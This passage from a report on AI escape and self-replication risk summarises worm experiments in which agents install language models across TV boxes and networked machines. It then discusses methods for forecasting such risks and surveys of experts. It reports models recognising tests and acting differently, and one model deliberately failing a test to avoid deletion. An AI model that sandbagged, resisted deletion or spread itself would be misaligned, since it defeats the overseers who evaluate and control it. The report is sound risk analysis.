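Zhou and Freeman also considered what a very large outbreak could do, using the example of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers estimated that the copies together would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 high-end data-centre chips. At the speed they measured on the 15 boxes, the copies would produce only about two-thirds of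 that.

Renting forty chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $80 an hour. An AI running on two million TV boxes might therefore be extremely hard to remove but still have less compute than a small company. It could use the boxes for harm that botnets already do, such as flooding websites with traffic, but they would give it little computing power for its own reasoning.

A smaller model would be faster. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as the larger model on the TV boxes, and passed six of eight simple checks. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and asked for a garage light that wasn't listed, it tried to switch the light on anyway. A version with 4 billion parameters would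 not fit alongside the computer's normal work. This was one evening's test on one machine, but it illustrates the trade-off between a model small enough to run quickly and one reliable enough to finish a complicated job.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

An ordinary worm can run only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could work out on its own how to install a language model on different hardware. They had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model install the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming computer and a small board for developers. Qwen succeeded on eight of them by reading error messages and writing its own fixes.

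The researchers also let the agent leave notes on what it had tried. When an attempt failed or got stuck, their software started a new one with the notes from earlier attempts. 华尔街见闻 reports that over six generations, the success rate was 45% in the first and between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the model's weights. The researchers also let the small model ask a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice, but this did not help because the small model didn't know what to ask when it was badly stuck.

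Improvements of this size matter because replication takes four steps. The agent has to find a target, gain the right to run programs on it, set up the model and start the next round. An agent with a 45% chance of success at each step would complete the cycle about 4% of the time, while one with an 84% chance would complete it about half the time. But the notes improved only the set-up step, and notes about one device will be less useful on a very different one.

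### Spreading across eight machines

The most widely reported experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices on an isolated network. Zhou and Freeman placed an AI worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven machines in the fifth.

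Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026.

The worm again installed the 8-billion-parameter Llama, not GLM-5.2 itself. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Llama's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory in one of the TV boxes used in the other experiment. So even this smaller model would probably not have run on a single box.

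### The objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. According to Nolan, Kurtzer complained that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password or login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it had still failed to show what its headline suggested.

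He is right that the orders prevent the experiment from showing whether an AI would spread on its own initiative. But the experiment is still evidence of what a criminal could do, since a criminal would give the same orders. Similarly, the fact that a person launched the programs doesn't weaken this evidence. Someone has to start any worm, and the important question is whether it can then keep spreading without that person's help.

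The open access is a more serious limitation, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge it. Saxton reports them as saying that leaving out the login makes the results an upper bound. The same models should do no better, and probably worse, against machines with some protection, though later models could exceed that bound. Real household devices can be poorly protected too, which is how Mirai and Kimwolf both grew so large and why Britain has banned weak default passwords on new connected devices. But the experiment does not show how many real devices are as open as the test machines, or how well the worm would spread if most nearby machines were less open.

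The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also records the criticism that the controlling model ran elsewhere. I think this is the more damaging of the two criticisms.

GLM-5.2 made the worm's decisions, but the worm never copied that model. Switching GLM-5.2 off would have stopped the spread, although the small models already installed could have kept running. None of the trials showed that one of those small models could carry on the attack, as self-replication requires.

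Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning depends on small models becoming as capable as GLM-5.2, so that the same model could both make the decisions and spread. That may well happen, but a model with 26 billion parameters would still have to run on the slow hardware they measured.

### What each study tested

To spread in the real world, an AI would also have to keep obtaining compute and survive attempts to remove it. Both are stages in METR's model, and RepliBench includes separate tasks on each. Pan and colleagues saw some systems survive a shutdown command. The table covers the other conditions.

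| Study | Getting into the machine | Installing a working model | Copies making more copies | Copying without an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | assumed | tested, with the AI's own weights | not clearly measured | a few cases |
| Black and colleagues | mainly tested renting compute instead | tested as separate tasks | tested as a separate task | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | assumed | largely assumed, since the cluster could start copies | not tested | tested |
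| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | tested on easy targets with no defences | tested; only the Qwen agents copied themselves | tested across three successive targets | not tested |
| Toronto worm | tested; every machine had a known flaw | tested on some of the captured machines | tested, up to seven generations | not tested |
| Zhou and Freeman, TV boxes | assumed | people did it | not tested | not tested |
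| Zhou and Freeman, eight machines | assumed; no login required | tested; GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model | tested only with GLM-5.2 in control from elsewhere | not tested |

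## Why is it so hard to put a probability on such an event?

No experiment has yet combined every step an AI would need to escape and keep spreading, so forecasters have to estimate the probability of the whole event indirectly. They look for similar events in the past, break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities, average the opinions of people who have studied it, or test current models and extrapolate. With any of these methods, choices that look minor can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

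### Which past events are similar enough?

Forecasters have no earlier escape to study, so they have to use reference classes that only partly fit. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried a large number of them to find a starting probability that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction by 2070. His results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases he used and how he combined them.

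| Past cases | What the percentages measure | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | chance that one kills everybody, extrapolated from smaller incidents | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
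| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioweapons | chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, and there are reasonable arguments for and against every row. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached new continents. If intelligence itself makes a newcomer dangerous, as most arguments about AGI assume, those extinctions are directly relevant. But people killed those animals by hunting them and taking their land, and an AI might have no reason to do either. An asteroid is a poor comparison because it can't respond to what defenders do. But astronomers can count asteroids, while the case for an AI catastrophe is mostly argument, which might justify a lower probability.

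Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In his results, the more weight people give to what humans did to other species, the more they should worry. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't establish how much weight that comparison deserves.

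Even the estimate in a single row can vary widely depending on how past cases are counted. To estimate the danger of a new invention when no invention has ever wiped people out, he used a standard statistical rule that puts the chance for the next case at 0.5 / (*n* + 1) after *n* harmless ones. With 81 threatening inventions, the chance is 0.61%. If the same inventions are grouped into about seven broad categories, it is 6.3%. Another common rule, 1 / (*n* + 2), would double the lower figure to 1.2%. The record is also biased, because nobody could have written down a case in which everyone died.

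The probability changes again if the event is something other than extinction. Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of the resources people now control AGI would come to control, and his starting estimates ranged from 5% to 60%. He considers AI much more likely to take over a large share of resources than to kill everyone, so two people who seem to disagree about "AI catastrophe" may have different events in mind.

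### Earlier runaway forecasts

Two earlier scares seem closer to the forecasts of spreading AI, because both involved a process that would keep itself going until nothing was left. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe checked the idea and thought this would not happen. A later report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), explained that hot air would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it, so the burning would stop.

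The other scare came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could copy themselves. If each machine took a thousand seconds to make a copy, 36 doublings in ten hours would turn one machine into about 69 billion. Within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material first. People called this "grey goo". Drexler's arithmetic was correct, but nobody has built such a machine. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need machines that copy themselves in the open, so an accident of this kind was unlikely, though someone could still build them on purpose.

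These two false alarms are very weak evidence that forecasts of spreading AI are wrong too. By the rule Freitas-Groff used, they leave a 17% chance that the next such forecast comes true (0.5 / 3). They are also a biased selection, because they leave out a forecast that came true. In 1933 Leo Szilard correctly predicted another runaway process, a nuclear chain reaction, at a time when leading physicists dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Adding his forecast gives one success in three, and under the same rule, the chance that the next one comes true is then 38%.

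The 1940s case is more useful as an example of how to settle such a question. The physicists had to compare the heat going in with the heat going out, and they knew enough about nuclei to estimate both. For AI, the equivalent questions are whether it copies itself faster than people remove it and, for a software explosion, whether *r* is above 1. Nobody has compared the rates of copying and removal in the wild, and estimates of *r* fall both above and below 1.

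### Multiplying the steps

If no past event is close enough, a forecaster can break the future event into steps and estimate each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the best-known calculation of its kind. He asked whether all of the following would happen by 2070, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

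1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth using (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
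5. This grows until people have permanently lost nearly all power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A list like this makes it easy to see where people disagree, but small errors in the same direction compound across the steps. If each of the six steps has a 50% chance, the final probability is 1.6%. At 60% each it is 4.7%, at 80% it is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Few people could say with any confidence whether a step such as "people have strong incentives to build it" deserves 80% or 90%, yet choosing 90% over 80% for every step doubles the final probability.

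Yudkowsky has argued that such lists tend to make anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although one outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, the stages were clearly connected, since whatever helped a candidate survive the early ones would also help him in the later ones.

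A simple example shows how much this connection can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who doesn't know which is the case would give each step a 50% chance and multiply to get a 1.6% chance that all six happen. The true figure is about 27%, because there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and all six steps then happen 53% of the time.

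Carlsmith's defenders can reply that he avoided this mistake, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. In the example, a forecaster who reasoned this way would give the first step 50%, the second 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%, which multiply to the correct 27%. But people may not be able to do this in practice. To estimate the fifth step properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which four worrying things have already happened, and answer as someone living in that world.

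Another complaint is that a list of steps covers only one route to disaster. If there were three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 14%. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, took this further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argued that the list should be of what has to go right for people to survive, because many things do. If survival needs six things and each has a 90% chance, people survive only 53% of the time. Multiplying the chances of a list of steps makes the outcome they lead to look unlikely, so the choice of what to list can decide the answer before anyone estimates a probability.

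A small survey offers limited evidence of how much the format distorts people's answers. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a forecasting competition in 2022, Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and about the overall probability that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI. The average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The steps gave results only about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct answers. This is weak support for the method, because people who had just worked through the steps may have adjusted their overall answer to match. Respondents also understood the word "aligned" in different ways.

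### What if the argument is wrong?

A calculation can be correct at every step and still rest on a false assumption. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by assurances that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then:

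P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The first part is about 1 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. A better calculation that reduced the claimed risk to one in a billion would only lower the total to about 10 in a million, because the second part would not change.

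Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe objected to the story and maintained that ignition was impossible. Such a limit is hard to apply anyway, because correcting a calculated risk of one in a million to 11 in a million would push it over the limit. Weapons physicists of the same generation did make serious mistakes. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT, but they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The test released the energy of 15 million tonnes, and its fallout reached inhabited islands.

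Arguments about AI are much less secure than calculations in nuclear physics, so the correction for possible error should be larger. It applies to both optimists and pessimists, but it changes very small estimates proportionally more than very large ones. Suppose an optimist's argument puts the risk at 0.1%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The corrected estimate is 2.1%, or 21 times the original. Now suppose a pessimist's argument puts the risk at 90%, with a 30% chance that it is flawed and a risk of 5% if it is. The corrected estimate is about 65%, a reduction of less than a third.

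Not every tiny estimate should go up, because the result depends heavily on how high the risk would be if the argument failed, and that number is usually a guess. In the physicists' example, if the risk after a flaw were also one in a million, the total would stay at one in a million. To choose the number sensibly, a forecaster has to ask how dangerous such things are in general, which raises the dispute about past cases again.

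### How to average disagreeing estimates

When careful people disagree, averaging their estimates can give very different results depending on the kind of average used. If three estimates of the risk are 0.1%, 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 17%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1.7%.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest number. If the most worried person changes their estimate from 50% to 5%, the mean falls from 17% to 2%. The geometric mean is just as sensitive to the lowest number. If the least worried person changes their estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean falls tenfold to 0.17%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. In Freitas-Groff's table, the arithmetic mean for the arrival of a more intelligent species is 6.7% and the geometric mean is 0.5%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean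 zero, so he replaced such values with the next most extreme one.

Bates built his essay on this difference. He used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had devised for estimating how common alien civilisations are. A computer picks a value for each step from a range of plausible ones, instead of using one best guess, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible risks. Most of these risks were low, and Bates concluded that the risk of catastrophe was more likely than not to be under 3%. His single best estimate was 1.6%, less than a tenth of what the same people's average answers gave.

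The overall probability often comes out low because one very unlikely step is enough to make it low. Suppose each of six steps independently has a 20% chance of being nearly impossible. There is then a 74% chance that at least one of them is nearly impossible, which would make the whole event unlikely, even though each step on its own is probably a real possibility.

Readers of the essay objected to the headline figure, and they had a good point. If the three numbers at the start describe three equally likely worlds, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean. Among 3,000 planets, with 1,000 of each kind, disaster would strike one of the first kind, ten of the second and 500 of the third, for a total of 511, or 17%. By the same logic, if the computer draws each step independently from the survey answers, the arithmetic mean of its results must equal the product of the average answers, which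 was 18.7%. The simulation can show that the risk is unevenly spread without reducing the overall risk.

A geometric mean makes more sense when the numbers are several people's opinions about one world. A forecaster who gives 0.1% where others give 1% may know something they don't, and an arithmetic mean would almost ignore that. For this reason, forecasting researchers often take the geometric mean of the odds, which is about 2.1% in the example. This has worked well on ordinary questions whose answers were soon known. Nobody knows whether it works for a risk like this one, where extreme opinions may reflect people's temperament or social circle more than private knowledge.

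Treating the steps as independent draws is a further problem, because someone who thinks AI will be easy to control probably also thinks that people would catch an escaped one. If all six steps depend on the same underlying doubt, the 74% in the example falls back to 20%. Bates acknowledged that his result holds only under particular assumptions about how the steps fit together. His practical advice is still fairly sound despite these objections. If most possible worlds are safe and a few are very dangerous, it is more useful to find out which kind we live in than to refine the average risk.

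### Why a track record can't settle it

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance each year that an AI will permanently escape and spread, and another gives 0.1%. After ten years in which nothing happens, their total penalties differ by about 0.001. A single ordinary forecast that gave 60% to something that didn't happen adds 0.36 to a forecaster's total, more than 360 times that difference. Errors on questions about elections and wars would therefore far outweigh any difference the score could show between forecasts about AI.

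A year without such an event is weak evidence for a forecast of 0.1% a year over one of 1%. It is about 1.009 times as likely if the lower forecast is right (0.999 divided by 0.99). It would take about 254 such years for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. After ten years, someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely should give the lower one a probability of only 52%.

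Higher forecasts are easier to test. After about 22 years without such an event, the evidence favors a forecast of 0.1% a year over one of 10% a year by ten to one. Against a forecast of 50% a year, it reaches that ratio within four years. But all these figures assume that the yearly risk stays the same, which hardly anyone believes. Most people who are worried about AI think the risk is low until systems reach some level of ability and then rises steeply. They also expect quiet years before that point, so such years are almost no evidence against their view.

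An escape would immediately favour a 1% forecast over a 0.1% forecast by ten to one, but in the worst case no one would survive to compare them.

Researchers can score forecasts of smaller events instead, such as the break-outs of 2026, but they learn little if both sides thought those events fairly likely. Suppose the pessimists had given a break-out by 2026 a 90% chance and the optimists 60%. The break-outs were then 1.5 times as likely on the pessimists' view as on the optimists'. Someone who had given the pessimists a 10% chance of being right should raise that to about 14%. To learn more, the two sides would have to name in advance some events on which their predictions differ sharply.

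### When models suspect a test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, so even the thousands of tests that developers can run in a week may not show how likely a rare event is. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that it could help a deceptive system hide its behaviour until it is in use, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

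AI models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave lower rates for earlier models, with 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. The studies measured awareness in different ways, so the figures don't form a single trend.

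Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do something dangerous if it believed a situation was real. If the model believed a test was real, the test would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time, so a clean result would lower the probability from 10% to 1.1%. Now suppose the model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test would then expose a dangerous model only 3.6% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability only to 9.7%.

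More tests may help little, because the model's suspicion that it is being tested probably depends on the scenario. Finding an unguarded copy of its own weights looks much more like a test than being asked to tidy a spreadsheet does. If the 4% of cases in which the model suspects nothing are the routine ones, they provide little evidence of how it would handle a chance to escape. If suspicion were random instead, 100 clean results would lower the probability to about 0.3%, because the model would almost certainly have mistaken a few of the tests for reality.

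This argument assumes that a model will behave differently if it suspects a test. A model can instead notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. Hobbhahn reported that models don't always do this. They did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Results from models that spot tests may therefore make those models look safer than they are, though his talk doesn't show how large the effect is for the models of late 2026.

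Anthropic, which developed those models, hasn't published an answer either, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated behaviour tests with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this seemed to influence a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of which way the choices changed or by how much. The correction needed would be very different if the model became more careful in those cases than if it merely mentioned its suspicion.

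What a model writes is an unreliable guide to whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%. IAPS also describes a model that worked out every correct answer to a test, then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion. If models do this often, tests could understate both what an AI can do and what it is inclined to do. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have access to a model's internals, so that they can look for awareness the model doesn't express and try switching it off.

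### METR's review of Anthropic's case

AI companies face these difficulties together when they try to show that their own models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning ones with harmful tendencies their developer didn't intend, is low. The argument rests on eight main claims, several of which have parts of their own. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in every context is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which people tried to train bad behaviour into a model, a study of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these lines of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

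Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone starts at even odds and each of the four pieces of evidence cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three. If the four are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 81 and the probability is about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same tests, and models can recognize those tests, the odds may fall by a factor of only three, which leaves 25%. The real case lies somewhere in between. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have caught those models misbehaving, though the study of the training process depends less on this. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that test awareness may be more widespread than it believes.

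METR (2026) had already warned in March, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, that test awareness might weaken the company's assessment. In October it published a review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

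Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training good behaviour. Their main reason weakens as models become more capable. A forecaster who applied the review's "low" rating to the systems of 2028 would be assuming that safeguards and training will by then keep the risk low, as limited ability did in 2026.

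## What probabilities have forecasters given, and why do they disagree?

Several organisations have asked people for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched a panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. FRI also questions superforecasters and members of the public. Its newest survey on AI disasters ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and FRI published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

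FRI asked about disasters of two sizes. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

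The larger was a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. FRI asked for one answer assuming slow AI progress until 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would get that large, because they expected smaller ones to push governments into action first.

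The results FRI highlighted include no forecast of AI escaping or copying itself, so none of these figures is the probability that an AI will go rogue. A self-copying AI that did ten times as much damage as the NotPetya worm would count as the smaller disaster, even if a criminal group controlled it throughout. One that behaved like the Conficker worm, occupying millions of machines for years and doing little with them, would count as neither disaster, even though nobody could get rid of it.

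### The 2022 tournament

FRI had asked about the larger disaster before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They also estimated the chance that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Rose Hadshar and FRI later wrote up the AI results. The table compares the participants' median answers with those of the 2026 experts.

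| Event | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2026 experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| | 2026 experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| | 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2022 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
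| | 2022 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The table can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022. FRI questioned different experts in the two years, only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and those experts did not have to assume anything about the pace of progress.

Forecasts depend heavily on the severity of the event. The superforecasters of 2022 thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Many teams also saw a big difference between a disaster and human extinction. Some argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down.

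FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. People who were good at this tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the best fifth gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That is suggestive at most, since the best fifth was five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

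### How the question changes the answer

The figure that newspapers quote most often comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it reached. It asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave people permanently without power over their future, to a similarly severe degree. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

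AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control future AI systems. The median was 10%. This is inconsistent with the lower median for the broader question, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, and it can't be more probable than all of them combined. Naming a particular route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine. The answers that look inflated are therefore the ones that bear most directly on AI escaping human control. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, the share of researchers who gave a very bad outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

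Wording affected dates even more. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the alarming headlines that followed. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts replied that people had underrated the survey because they misunderstood its method. The method does seem better than the critics allow, but a larger sample or a higher response rate would not fix the inconsistent answers. Many of these researchers had probably never worked out a probability of human extinction before somebody asked them for one.

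Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the 5% question. The audience's median answer before the event was around 50%. People who attend an evening event about AI risk are not a random sample, and the organisers had also changed the question by adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank space.

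FRI also had a problem with question format in its own panel. An early survey asked panellists what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and FRI reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ widely. For example, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects everyone to agree afterwards on whether it happened, might sensibly predict that nobody on the panel will choose "rapid". FRI corrected its report after readers pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

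The word "catastrophe" causes even more confusion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. FRI's experts, looking about as far ahead, gave the catastrophe they were asked about a 1% chance, even with rapid progress.

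The two panels evidently had different outcomes in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the MIT study, lists the risks that stayed above 10% even if people took practical precautions. They include inequality and unemployment, which could be catastrophic in some sense without killing anybody, as well as dangerous capabilities, the category closest to this report's subject.

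Surveys that don't ask for a probability can give a different impression. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. People can also want caution without thinking catastrophe is likely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

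### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If differences in wording were the main reason forecasters disagree, people who agreed on a definition and talked for long enough should end up with similar numbers. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

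Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so their remaining disagreement was probably not due to misunderstanding.

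The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
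| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

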